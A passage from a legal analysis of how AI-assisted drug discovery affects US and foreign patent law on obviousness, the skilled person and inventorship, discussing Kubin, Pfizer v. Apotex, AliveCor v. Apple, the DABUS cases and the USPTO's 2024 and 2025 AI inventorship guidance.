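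With the NAIL gene, unlike the chemist's molecule, the chance of finding an answer was about the same as the chance of finding the claimed answer. Anyone who followed Valiante's protocol could expect to end up with DNA covered by the claim, and the Federal Circuit found nothing in the record to suggest otherwise. The claim covered DNA for any protein that binds the same partner and is at least 80% identical to a stretch of 200 amino acids, so up to 40 of them could differ. Obtaining any DNA within that range was enough to make the claim obvious, so *Kubin* is a closer precedent for a claim to a family of molecules than for a claim to one structure.

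### When testing is routine

The court had considered more mundane research in *Pfizer, Inc. v. Apotex, Inc.* (2007), two years before *Kubin* and a few weeks before *KSR*. Pfizer's blood-pressure drug Norvasc contains a salt of amlodipine. Pfizer had first chosen the maleate salt, but the tablets were chemically unstable and the mixture stuck to the manufacturing equipment. James Wells, a manager at Pfizer, proposed seven substitutes for maleate. His colleagues tested the resulting salts, and he recommended the besylate version, which Pfizer then patented. Apotex, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the choice of besylate was obvious.

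The trial judge upheld the patent because he found that nobody could reliably predict how a salt would affect a drug, and he considered besylate an odd choice because only about 1 in 400 approved drugs used it. The Federal Circuit reversed. A 1977 article had listed 53 salt-forming ingredients already used in approved drugs, and one of Pfizer's own inventors testified that it "would have been a mistake" to pick a new one. Apart from hydrochloride, nearly all 53 were rare, so besylate's rarity proved little. Maleate's instability came from a double bond that besylate lacked, and other patents described besylate's advantages in other drugs. This evidence narrowed the 53 candidates to a few.

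Ni cites the Federal Circuit's remark that costly techniques can be routine, but the decision didn't depend on the cost of the tests. The court held the salt obvious because a skilled person would already have expected it to work and "merely had to verify that expectation". It contrasted this with trial and error in search of a new compound that nothing in the prior art suggested. The ruling therefore helps a company attack a patent on a choice from a short list of known options. It gives much less support to an argument that a wholly new molecule is obvious, even if testing each of a model's suggestions is routine.

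The Federal Circuit also required the skilled person to have a reasonable expectation of success, not a guarantee, and applied that test to the besylate salt in particular. Wells had expected each of his seven candidates to form a salt, and thought any of them might fix the tablets. If 1 in 10 of the molecules a model suggests binds, a chemist should expect any particular one to fail. Under *Pfizer*, a 10% chance looks too low to make that molecule obvious, although the court never put a number on "reasonable".

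Mondaq's *Over Three Dissents Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Norvasc® Decision* reports that three judges dissented when the full Federal Circuit declined to rehear *Pfizer v. Apotex*. One dissenting judge argued that the panel's reliance on routine testing violated the sentence in § 103 that forbids refusing a patent because of how the invention was made. The panel had anticipated this objection and said the testing mattered only because the prior art had already predicted the results.

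The panel's answer works in principle, but much of the evidence for that expectation came from Pfizer's own staff, including Wells's list of candidates and his testimony about why he chose them. Similarly, if the chemist testifies that she used the AI model everyone in her field uses and picked its top suggestion, a judge could treat that as evidence that other chemists would have done the same.

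### A heart monitor with machine learning

The court considered machine learning in *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025). AliveCor held three patents on detecting arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. In one version, a smartwatch uses light to track the wearer's blood flow. If the heart rate seems irregular, the system prompts the wearer to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity.

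Some of AliveCor's claims added machine learning, but none required a particular type of algorithm. One added "determining a presence of said arrhythmia using a machine learning algorithm" to the basic method.

Apple challenged the patents before the patent office's appeal board. Its main piece of prior art was Shmueli, an application for a wrist-worn device that took continuous light measurements and prompted an ECG when it detected something irregular. For the machine learning, Apple relied on two papers:

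- Hu 1997 described an algorithm that classified heartbeats in ECGs, combining a classifier tuned on many patients with a small amount of data from the individual patient.
- Li 2012 used machine learning to reduce false alarms in intensive care. Its system drew on up to 114 features from ECGs, light sensors and, optionally, blood-pressure readings.

AliveCor objected that Hu 1997 hadn't used machine learning the way the patents did. The board replied that a different source of heart data wouldn't have deterred a skilled person, given how much machine learning could improve accuracy. It also found that people in the field had "both interest and success in adapting machine learning to various biomedical applications". It held every claim in the three patents obvious.

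The Federal Circuit affirmed in March 2025. On the facts, it asked only whether substantial evidence supported the board's findings. It thought AliveCor read the two papers too narrowly, and cited *KSR* on ordinary creativity. A skilled person could therefore apply machine learning to light-sensor data even if neither paper described that exact use. Because AliveCor claimed machine learning only in general, Apple had to show only that using it in general was obvious. AliveCor might have had a better case if it had claimed a specific and unusual algorithm.

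Some of the claims required using an ECG to confirm an arrhythmia, and AliveCor also argued that Shmueli didn't describe this. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the board had reasonably read Shmueli as describing a feedback loop that compares the two kinds of measurement.

A judge at the US International Trade Commission had already reached a different result in 2022. The judge found that Apple had a "strong" initial case for obviousness, but that secondary considerations, including unusually strong industry praise and some commercial success, outweighed it. AliveCor argued on appeal that Apple should have given the evidence of these considerations to the patent office's board. The Federal Circuit refused to consider the argument because AliveCor had never raised it with the board.

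### Does *AliveCor* give the skilled person AI?

Ni reads *AliveCor* as explicitly endorsing a skilled person with access to machine learning. Ni therefore reasons that a skilled person in drug research can arguably use any machine-learning algorithm in the prior art, whatever its original purpose. Ni finds support in *Kubin*, where the court credited the skilled person with advanced laboratory techniques, and in *Pfizer*.

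This reading goes further than the ruling. In *AliveCor*, machine learning was a feature of the product, and the court didn't consider whether a skilled person would have used it to come up with the heart monitor. Putting a spell-checker in a phone might be obvious, but that doesn't mean engineers use spell-checkers to design phones. The chemist's model, by contrast, helps her find the molecule but isn't part of what she wants to patent.

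The board's view of the skilled person also makes a broad reading difficult. AliveCor complained that Apple's expert, Bernard Chaitman, knew too little about machine learning. The board replied that advanced skills in computer science and machine learning were "not prerequisites" for a skilled person in this field, and the Federal Circuit found no error. According to Ni, the board had said that the skilled person might belong to a team that included computer scientists. But for these claims, the skilled person needed only a general understanding of what machine learning could do with heart data.

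This part of the ruling doesn't exclude ready-made drug-design models from ordinary skill, because a chemist may not need special expertise to run one. It does weaken Ni's suggestion that ordinary creativity extends to adjusting such models. The skilled person in AliveCor applied a known type of method to a new kind of heart signal. Adjusting a sensitive molecular model to improve its performance is a different task, and a court would need evidence that ordinary chemists could do it.

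*AliveCor* still offers a useful analogy. The board's finding of "interest and success" describes the sort of evidence that could show a research tool is ordinary, such as papers in which people in the field used it and got good results. But *Kubin* is a better precedent for a skilled person who does research with AI, because Kubin and Goodwin actually used cloning to obtain what they claimed. A company attacking the chemist's patent under *Kubin* would want to prove that, before she filed,

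1. her protein was a known target for a drug,
2. chemists in her field knew how to use a suitable model, and
3. the model could be expected to lead them to a molecule covered by her claim.

The third point would usually be the hardest to prove. *Kubin*, *Pfizer* and *AliveCor* leave open whether such evidence would be enough when the research tool is an AI model.

### How closely courts examine the skilled person

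Adding AI to the skilled person's tools would matter less if judges rarely examined what that person can do. In *The Ghost in the Patent System*, Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen (2022) studied how American courts use the skilled person. They found 7,053 court opinions that mentioned patents and the skilled person, and had coders read a random sample of 690.

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen measured how thoroughly judges reasoned in a set of 500 cases, 318 of which included at least one ruling about the skilled person. Coders rated the reasoning as shallow if the court gave little or no explanation or evidence, moderate if it gave some, and deep if it thoroughly considered what the skilled person would know or do. Only 12% of trial court opinions and 6% of appeal opinions were moderate, and no more than 3% at either level were deep. Courts also seldom mentioned the standard factors for setting the level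 of skill. The most common factor, the type of problems that come up in the field, appeared in just over 4% of the cases with a relevant ruling.

In *Kubin*, the Federal Circuit discussed at length what cloning could do but never specified the skilled person's education or experience. In *Pfizer*, the trial judge defined the skilled person as having a bachelor's degree in pharmaceutical science or analytical chemistry and some experience with drugs. That definition had little to do with the appeal, which depended on what such a person would have tried and expected.

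Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen found that appeal courts rejected a trial court's legal definition of the skilled person in fewer than 1% of appeals with a relevant ruling, but reversed findings about how that person would behave, such as whether the person would combine two documents, in 16%. AI may therefore influence cases mainly through testimony about what ordinary chemists would have tried. A judge could keep the usual definition, based on degrees and years of work, and still find a molecule obvious because those chemists would have used an AI model.

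*KSR* only modestly increased how much courts discussed the skilled person. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen compared opinions from the five years before and after it and found that references to the skilled person rose from 1.45 to 1.68 per thousand words, or about 16%. In the 580 opinions they could match to a single patent, courts did not say more about the skilled person when an invention combined distant fields. That is discouraging for AI-assisted drug research, where a court may have to decide how much an ordinary chemist knows about computing.

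The study's word counts are a crude measure of reasoning, and a judge has little reason to explain a point that nobody disputes. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen read the parties' briefs in 101 appeals and found only 11 in which a party challenged the substance of the lower court's treatment of the skilled person. The sample also covers a long period of American history and ends in early 2021, before generative AI was in wide use. Lawyers may argue about the skilled person much more once a model's abilities could decide whether a valuable patent survives, but they would be asking judges for a kind of analysis that courts have seldom written down.

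### Chatbots as evidence in Europe

Lawyers at the European Patent Office have tried asking a chatbot what the skilled person would think. In *T 1193/23* (2025), one of the office's Boards of Appeal considered a patent on safely starting and stopping the rotors of a yarn-spinning machine. The owner, Rieter, needed to distinguish its method from an earlier one that continuously monitored the gap in a rotor's bearing. It argued that its claim required a single check instead, and at the hearing it read out answers from ChatGPT that supported this reading of the German wording.

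The Board of Appeal called ChatGPT's answer irrelevant, because the words of a claim have to be read as a skilled person would understand them. It said the growing use of chatbots didn't justify assuming that their answers reflect that understanding, since the user doesn't know what data the model was trained on and the answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The board suggested technical literature as better evidence, but Rieter had supplied none. Rieter also hadn't filed the chatbot's answers in writing, so the board couldn't take their exact content into account. The board found that the main version of the claim wasn't new, and IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* reports that it revoked the patent.

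The law firm GJE, in *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO*, describes two similar decisions. In *T 0206/22*, a party again used ChatGPT to interpret a claim, and the board replied that a chatbot isn't the same as a specialist in a well-defined technical field. The chatbot's answer could also draw on documents published after the relevant date. In *T 0535/21*, a party quoted Microsoft Copilot on whether microcontrollers are more secure than microprocessors. The board accepted that the answer might be right but wanted independent sources, and noted Copilot's own warning that AI-generated statements could be wrong.

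These decisions concern chatbots as evidence, not as tools. A board could reject ChatGPT's answers as evidence of what a chemist would understand and still find that ordinary chemists use AI in their research. *T 1193/23* and *T 0206/22* are also about the meaning of words in a claim, whereas obviousness depends on what a skilled person would have done. But the boards' worries about later documents and the wording of prompts apply to obviousness too.

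*Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach*, an article in the European patent attorneys' journal *epi Information*, raises a broader objection to using a language model's answers as evidence of obviousness. It argues that giving a model the technical problem that European examiners define, and relying on its answer, would confuse a legal fiction with a real-world experiment.

Hindsight bias is a real danger because the person who defines the problem has already seen the invention and may give away part of the solution. But human experts also answer questions that lawyers wrote after reading the patent, and tribunals still find their evidence useful. The practical objections about dates, training data and wording are stronger. Repeating the tests with different prompts could at least show how much the wording matters.

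## Court rulings and patent office guidance on who the inventor is

Courts judge obviousness from the viewpoint of a hypothetical person with ordinary skill in the field, but they decide inventorship by asking what the actual person conceived. The best-known court cases on AI and inventorship barely addressed that question, because Stephen Thaler, who brought them, said he hadn't conceived the inventions himself.

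### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, created an AI system called DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). He applied for patents on two of its outputs and named DABUS as the sole inventor of both: a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention, and a drinks container based on fractal geometry. According to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), he claimed that neither he nor anyone else met the traditional criteria for inventing them.

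The USPTO refused to accept DABUS as an inventor in 2020, a district court agreed in 2021, and the Federal Circuit affirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. As Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022) explains, the Supreme Court had already said that "individual" ordinarily means a human being, and the Federal Circuit found nothing in the Act to suggest Congress meant otherwise. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2023.

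The Federal Circuit held only that "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being. It said it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. Because Thaler said he had played no inventive role, no judge had to decide how large a role he would have needed to count as the inventor.

Courts elsewhere mostly agreed that an inventor must be human. The UK Supreme Court did so in December 2023, and added that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to patents on its output. It noted that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a sophisticated tool, and that the case might have gone differently if he had. A board of appeal at the European Patent Office had similarly said in 2021 that it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled against Thaler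 in January 2025, upholding a Tokyo court's 2024 decision.

German and Swiss courts refused to accept DABUS as the inventor but allowed Thaler to be named instead. In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a form that named Thaler and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court thought a human who had significantly influenced the result could be the inventor, but it didn't settle what kind of influence, or how much, is needed. In June 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court allowed the application to go ahead with Thaler as inventor.

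These two rulings are encouraging for people who invent with AI, but they were about what an applicant may write on a form. Nobody in either case tried to prove that Thaler had contributed too little to be the inventor, as a rival company trying to invalidate a patent would.

### What an inventor must have in mind

The leading American case on conception is about the AIDS drug AZT. In 1984, scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome tested AZT, a known compound, on two mouse viruses and got good results. By February 6, 1985, they had drafted a patent application on using AZT to treat AIDS, including doses, but had not yet seen it work against HIV. They had just sent a coded sample to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where Samuel Broder and Hiroaka Mitsuya had a test that used live HIV. On February 20, Broder reported that the sample was active.

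Two makers of generic drugs, Barr and Novopharm, later argued that the NIH scientists were co-inventors, since Burroughs Wellcome had only hoped its idea would work until the scientists' results came in. The Federal Circuit rejected that argument for five of the six patents in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994). An inventor needs "a specific, settled idea", not just a goal or a research plan, but doesn't have to know that the idea will work. Conception is complete once "only ordinary skill would be necessary" to carry the idea out, without extensive research or experimentation. Only testing remained when Burroughs Wellcome wrote its draft.

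Conceiving a new chemical also requires knowing its structure and a workable way to make it. In two earlier disputes over DNA, the court had found no conception until experiments revealed the sequence, even though the scientists knew which protein the DNA coded for. AZT did not raise this problem because chemists already knew its structure.

The sixth patent covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. The trial judge thought the increase was an obvious consequence of fighting the virus, so the company's scientists must have conceived it too. The Federal Circuit sent that patent back for more evidence. The company had to show that its own scientists "actually had in their minds" the idea it claimed, whether or not a skilled person could have thought of it.

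Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule to block a protein. She starts with a goal but no structure, and once the model gives her a structure, she can describe it. *Burroughs Wellcome* and *Thaler* leave open whether she formed that idea or only received it, and the USPTO has approached the question in two different ways.

### Two sets of American guidance

In the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), the office treated a person working alone with AI rather like a member of a team. It borrowed the test for joint inventors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), which has three parts, known as the Pannu factors. Each inventor must

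1. contribute significantly to the conception of the invention, or in some cases to making it work,
2. make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" compared with the whole invention, and
3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors.

A person who fails any one of these is not an inventor. The office wanted at least one human to pass the test for every claim in a patent, and told examiners to reject any claim where nobody did. It added five principles:

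1. Using AI does not stop someone from being an inventor.
2. Giving an AI system a problem may not be enough, but wording a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be.
3. Recognizing that an output is valuable isn't necessarily enough, especially if its value would be apparent to people of ordinary skill. Changing the output significantly may be enough, and sometimes so is a successful experiment with it.
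4. Designing, building or training an AI system for a specific problem can be enough.
5. Merely owning or overseeing the system is not.

The USPTO withdrew all of this in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) says that the Pannu factors are only for comparing humans with one another. An AI system isn't a person, so when one human works with AI there is no joint inventorship to analyze. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, which may "provide services and generate ideas". Examiners should ask only whether the human conceived the invention under the *Burroughs Wellcome* test.

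Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the blog Patent Docs, compare the change to a "point of emphasis" in sports, where the rules stay the same but referees watch for different things. They think the USPTO is telling examiners to read the same case law in a way that favors granting patents. That was probably the intention, since the USPTO's announcement of the new text, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), says the change carries out an executive order on American leadership in AI.

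As written, though, the 2025 test can be harder to pass. In 2024, a person needed to make a significant contribution, and AI could supply the rest. In 2025, the patent office asked whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning every feature the claim requires. The new test is more lenient only if a person can acquire that knowledge by reading a model's output, and the office didn't say whether that is allowed.

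Neither document binds the courts, and the 2024 guidance said explicitly that it lacked the force of law.

### The cancer compound under both

The USPTO published worked examples with its 2024 guidance, and one of them, *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, closely resembles the chemist's situation. A professor named Marisa wants a prostate cancer drug that binds to a mutated form of the androgen receptor protein. Her university has an AI system that predicts how strongly a compound will bind to a target. Lauren, a data scientist, trained it for general use. At Marisa's request, Raghu, an AI expert, runs about 20,000 known cancer-related compounds through the system and sorts the results. Marisa picks the top six.

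**Scenario 1.** Naz, who works for Marisa, makes all six compounds. The best one binds to the mutated protein but also to the normal one, which could cause side effects. Marisa and Naz study the shape of the mutated protein, work out how to change the compound, and produce a more selective version. The university claims the new compound and the method of finding and making it.

In 2024, the patent office said Marisa and Naz were the inventors for both claims. Lauren wasn't an inventor because she had trained the system with no particular problem in mind. Raghu wasn't one either, even though the method claim mentions the step he performed, because he had used only "the normal skill expected of one skilled in the art" to format the inputs and sort the outputs.

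The result for the compound should be the same under the 2025 guidance. Marisa and Naz designed the change themselves, so they knew the structure and how to make it. The Pannu factors still apply because several humans were involved and the office has to compare their contributions.

In **Scenario 2**, Raghu builds a second AI system that redesigns compounds. Marisa chooses five desirable properties, such as low toxicity, and writes a formula that scores molecules on them. Raghu trains the system to maximize the score, and Marisa synthesizes some of the molecules it suggests early on so that he can fine-tune it. They then give the system the six compounds, and it returns six new ones. Marisa synthesizes and tests these and finds one good candidate.

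In 2024, the patent office named Raghu and Marisa as the inventors of that candidate. They had built the system to solve this specific problem, which made the system "an essential building block" of the molecule, and Marisa had recognized what the molecule could do.

Under the 2025 guidance, it is unclear who invented the molecule. Before the system ran, Marisa and Raghu knew what properties they wanted but not the structure, which *Burroughs Wellcome* requires inventors to know. If anyone conceived the molecule, they did so after the output appeared. Marisa has the better claim, because she made the molecule, tested it and saw its value. Raghu's claim depends on whether building the tool counts as contributing to an idea that neither of them had yet. He could cite *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), in which the Federal Circuit recognized two scientists as joint inventors of a cancer treatment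 because they had supplied discoveries behind it, although they hadn't thought of the treatment itself. That decision is still good law, but the patent office has withdrawn the principle it drew from the case, along with the examples, according to Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*.

| Claimed molecule | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: humans redesign an AI pick | Marisa and Naz | Marisa and Naz |
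| Scenario 2: humans build an AI that designs it | Marisa and Raghu | Unclear: perhaps Marisa, perhaps both |
| Lone chemist names a protein and makes the model's top suggestion | Probably nobody | Unclear: the chemist, if reading the output counts |

### Does reading the output count?

The 2025 guidance cites an 1853 Supreme Court decision about Samuel Morse's telegraph, but only to show that inventors can use other people's ideas and help without making them co-inventors. The Court said it made no difference whether an inventor got his information from books or from talking to experts. A patent owner might argue that reading a model's output is no different, but Morse used what he learned to work out an idea of his own. The 2024 guidance had cited a case that weakens that argument, *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), where the Federal Circuit held that obtaining and appreciating someone else's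 invention doesn't amount to conceiving it.

In *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, the patent attorneys Goldstein and Holman (2026) think the human's conception may often be missing or incomplete. One of their examples is the antibiotic DN1. Researchers used generative models to produce nearly thirty million candidate structures, then narrowed them to 22 for synthesis and testing. DN1 proved potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections. Nobody knew its structure until a model generated it. Goldstein and Holman argue that the researchers may not be inventors if they only defined the problem.

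Two of the older cases Goldstein and Holman discuss suggest a fairly conventional way for a court to uphold a patent on a compound whose structure a model proposed. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), the person who first confirmed that a compound worked was not its inventor, because somebody else had already thought of the structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had previously conceived the active compound, so the researcher who picked it out from several was the inventor. If only a human mind can conceive an invention, then a model's list of structures isn't a prior conception, and the chemist who finds the one that works is in a similar position to the researcher in *Bergendahl*. Goldstein and Holman would presumably reply that this uses a legal fiction to ignore the machine's work. It does, but *Thaler* arguably requires that fiction.

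Another of Goldstein and Holman's examples is weaker than they suggest. Researchers identified TNF, a protein involved in inflammation, as a possible target in Castleman's disease, a rare disorder. An AI system asked to match approved drugs to diseases ranked adalimumab first, and a patient who took it went into long remission. Goldstein and Holman stress that the system chose from perhaps 24,000 drug products. But adalimumab is a well-known drug that blocks TNF. Once the researchers suspected TNF, an ordinary specialist might have thought of adalimumab without AI, in which case the model's contribution looks small.

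### When ordinary skill includes AI

The *Burroughs Wellcome* test depends on the skilled person, since conception is complete when only ordinary skill is needed to carry the idea out. If ordinary skill includes using AI, a less developed idea might count as conception, because others in the field could use a model to finish the work. That would make it easier to qualify as an inventor, but the same ability would make the result more likely to be obvious.

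The first half of this argument has some recent support. In May 2025, the Federal Circuit ruled in the long dispute between the University of California and the Broad Institute over who first conceived of CRISPR gene editing in plant and animal cells. The patent office's board had favored Broad, partly because the California scientists had expressed doubts about whether their system would work in those cells. According to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Circuit Vacates and Remands in Long-Pending Dispute over CRISPR IP*, the court said the board had focused on those doubts and failed to consider what routine methods and skill could achieve. If a routine laboratory method can help complete a conception, a routine AI model might too. However, the law professor Jacob Sherkow (2025), in *A "Bare Hope of A Result"*, calls the ruling self-contradictory and in tension with the doctrine of conception.

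The argument mostly fails for a claim to a single new molecule. The chemist must know the molecule's structure, and she doesn't learn it just because her colleagues have better tools. The Federal Circuit made the same point about the T-cell patent when it considered what the scientists had thought of, not what a skilled person could have thought of. In the earlier example, a chemist who tested 20 of a model's suggestions would probably find some molecule that binds, but almost certainly not the claimed one. So her vague idea isn't enough to lead even a skilled person with AI to the molecule she wants to patent.

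AI can do more of the work on features that the claim leaves open. Suppose the chemist thinks of joining a particular drug to a particular antibody with any chemical linker from a familiar class, and claims exactly that. A model then works out which linker is best. She had already thought of every claimed feature. If choosing a linker once took a year of research but now takes an ordinary chemist with AI a day, her conception is complete much earlier than it would have been before.

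That doesn't make her invention obvious, because the obviousness test doesn't assume that the skilled person starts with her idea. Her colleagues could have used their models to choose the linker, but they might never have thought of joining that drug to that antibody. The trade-off is a problem only when the human's idea was ordinary, like "find something that blocks this known protein". That idea is too vague to count as conception, and a skilled person would have had it too.

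Under the Pannu factors, a more capable skilled person makes inventorship harder to establish. Raghu failed in scenario 1 because running the model took only ordinary skill. As more work with AI comes within ordinary skill, less of it will qualify anyone as an inventor. The third of the 2024 principles had the same effect, since recognizing a good output counted for less if ordinary practitioners would have recognized it too. A higher level of ordinary skill therefore makes it easier to complete an idea but harder to qualify as an inventor by helping with someone else's.

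A patent owner's account of who conceived the invention also has to be consistent with the argument that it wasn't obvious. If the chemist says her idea was complete before she used the model, because any colleague could have worked out the rest, a rival will quote her when arguing that the molecule was obvious. If she says the model did something far beyond ordinary skill, the rival will argue that she hadn't conceived the molecule when she typed the prompt. She can reply that she conceived it afterwards, when she read and tested the output.

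If courts accept that, a chemist with a powerful private model could pass both the non-obviousness and inventorship tests with very little thought of her own. The molecule would look surprising to a skilled person who has only public tools, and she would become its inventor by reading the model's output and testing the molecule. That would add to Ni's worry that private models make drug patents too easy to get.

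### How rivals attack inventorship

Examiners seldom have reason to question inventorship. The office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and the application doesn't have to say whether they used AI. In its 2024 guidance, the office reminded applicants of their duty to disclose evidence that a named inventor's supposed contribution came from AI, but it expected that they would rarely need to submit anything. It also noted that examiners could ask for information. The 2025 guidance omits these points, but applicants still have a general duty to disclose information that matters to a patent.

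Most inventorship disputes therefore start in court, after someone has been sued. The AZT case shows two ways to use inventorship as a defense. Barr had obtained a license from the government, so if the NIH scientists had been co-inventors, Barr might have been free to sell the drug. Novopharm argued that omitting the scientists made the patents invalid, and that the patent holder had omitted them deceptively, which would have made the patents unenforceable.

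If an inventor used AI, a defendant would want to see her prompts. Courts require evidence beyond an inventor's own word for when she had an idea. In the AZT case, that evidence was the draft application. A saved prompt that describes an unusual ring of atoms and where it should go would help the chemist, while one that only names the protein would suggest that she started with only a goal. Litigants may also use the records in other ways. Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* advises lawyers to prepare for accusations that an AI tool found prior art the inventor should have disclosed, or that the applicant withheld an AI analysis.

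A mistake about inventors is usually fixable, because Section 256 of the Patent Act lets the patent office or a court add a missing inventor or remove a wrong one. In April 2026, the Federal Circuit confirmed that a patent that omits an inventor is invalid if the omission can't be corrected. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court's View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) describes the case, in which Fortress Iron sued a competitor over two patents on cable railings. Two employees of a Chinese contractor had helped with the design. Fortress added one of them as an inventor but couldn't find the other, Hua-Ping Huang. The law requires notice and a chance to be heard for everyone concerned, so the court could not add Huang, and both patents were invalid.

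Goldstein and Holman warn that a patent on an AI-assisted invention could name the wrong inventors and be impossible to correct. This would happen if a court decided that a model had contributed as much as a co-inventor, because an AI system can't be added as an inventor, whereas Huang could have been if someone had found him. They want Congress to let owners apply for patents without naming inventors.

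As stated, the argument works only if a court counts the AI as an inventor when deciding whether the patent omits one, but not when deciding whether the omission can be corrected. After *Thaler*, a court is more likely to say that an AI system isn't an inventor for either purpose, so the patent hasn't omitted one. The USPTO took that view in 2024, and said that being unable to list an AI system doesn't make an invention unpatentable. The more serious danger is that the named human never conceived the whole invention. In that case there is nobody to add, and the patent fails whether or not anyone calls the AI an inventor. If the model supplied only what is in claim 5, for example, the owner might be able to give up that claim and keep the rest.

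Leaving a human co-inventor off a patent is a more familiar problem, and AI adds a new person who might be left off, the model's developer. IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* (2025) considers whether the person who trained a company's drug-design model could be an unnamed co-inventor of every molecule its customers find. A co-inventor starts out as a co-owner, and in the US each owner can license the patent without asking the others. The patent office's 2024 examples suggest that the risk is low for general tools. Lauren didn't qualify as a co-inventor, and neither did Maverick, an engineer in the other example, which involves a part for a remote-controlled car. IPKat (2024) notes that Maverick knew nothing of the problem when training the system. Raghu did qualify, because he built his system for one particular task. A developer who tunes a model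 for a single client's protein is closer to Raghu, so the client would be wise to settle ownership by contract beforehand.

### Rules in other countries

Other countries also judge inventorship by the human contribution, but their tests differ in emphasis. Japanese courts require creative involvement in completing the characteristic part of the invention, roughly the part that sets it apart from earlier technology. For a new drug, that part is often the structure, so a chemist who took the structure from a model could find this test harder to meet than the German one. Chinese rules require a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features and exclude people who only organized the work or provided support. Under guidelines China's patent office issued at the end of 2024, a person who makes such a contribution with AI's help can be the inventor, but an invention that AI generated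 without such a human contribution can't have an inventor. Korean courts also rejected DABUS as an inventor, and they don't treat someone who supplied only a basic problem or idea as a co-inventor.

The European Patent Office requires a human name but does not check whether it is correct. National courts decide disputes about who was entitled to the patent. Canada is also more forgiving of mistakes than the US. In *Apotex Inc. v. Wellcome Foundation Ltd* (2002), the AZT case, one issue before its Supreme Court was whether Wellcome had left out the NIH scientists "wilfully" and "for the purpose of misleading", as the Canadian statute puts it. An honest mistake like Fortress Iron's would be much less dangerous under that rule.

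These differences matter to applicants who file abroad first. An applicant can normally use the date of an earlier foreign application in the US, but the USPTO won't allow this if the foreign application names an AI system as the sole inventor. In 2021, South Africa, which registers patents without examining their merits, granted Thaler a patent that named an AI system as the sole inventor. If the foreign application names both a human and an AI system, the applicant can keep the earlier date by listing only the human in the US application. Without that date, the examiner judges obviousness against later prior art and later tools.

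## Patent office consultations on AI and ordinary skill

In February 2024, the USPTO issued guidance on inventorship that was entirely about AI. Its *Updated Guidance for Making a Proper Determination of Obviousness* (2024), issued two weeks later, mentions AI only in a footnote, where the office said it was still seeking the public's views and would publish more notices "as warranted".

In the rest of the guidance, the office reminds examiners how to apply *KSR*. They should be flexible about what the prior art suggests and why a skilled person might modify it, but they have to explain their reasoning and support it with facts. Two of the Federal Circuit decisions it discusses show what this could mean for AI tools. In *Intel v. Qualcomm* (2021), the court held that a general aim such as saving energy can be a good reason to modify a device, even though nearly every electronics engineer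 shares it. In *Arendi v. Apple* (2016), it held that an appeal to "common sense" can't replace evidence and analysis.

Suppose an examiner rejects the chemist's molecule because any chemist would have used a model to look for a better binder. After *Intel*, the rejection doesn't fail just because every chemist wants better binders. But the examiner would still need evidence that ordinary chemists used such models when she applied for the patent, and a reason to think a model would have led them to her molecule. Under *Arendi*, simply asserting that AI could have found it would not be enough.

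Manatt's law-firm note *U.S. Patent Office Updates Guidance on Obviousness but Sidesteps Use of AI* lists questions that the office left open, including whether an examiner can use AI to supply the reason for combining two documents and what happens if AI finds prior art that human searchers would have missed. Existing law largely answers the second question, because the skilled person is presumed to know all the relevant prior art, however obscure. The first is harder, and the office raised it with the public, among other subjects, two months later.

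### Fifteen questions

The USPTO began collecting opinions on AI and ordinary skill in 2019. Its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes the earlier responses. In the first round, many commenters expected AI to change how examiners and courts assess the skilled person. Some thought it would make no difference because a machine isn't a person, and others warned that AI hadn't yet reached every field.

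By 2023, some commenters wanted a much stricter rule, under which whatever AI contributed to an invention would count as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant showed otherwise. The USPTO cites as examples a car industry group and, in a joint reply, the Public Innovation Project and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. An automatic rule would be hard to reconcile with the last sentence of § 103, under which the way an invention was made can't defeat a patent.

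The request of April 30, 2024 contained fifteen questions. The office said it had taken no position on any of them. Five were about documents written by AI and whether they count as prior art. Most of the others were about the skilled person, and they included

- whether the "person" has to be human, and how AI tools affect that person's level of skill,
- how the office should find out which AI tools are in common use in a field,
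- whether prior art from distant fields becomes relevant because AI can search it,
- how to judge the expectation of success when an AI system's output varies from run to run, and
- what to do about models trained on information from after the filing date.

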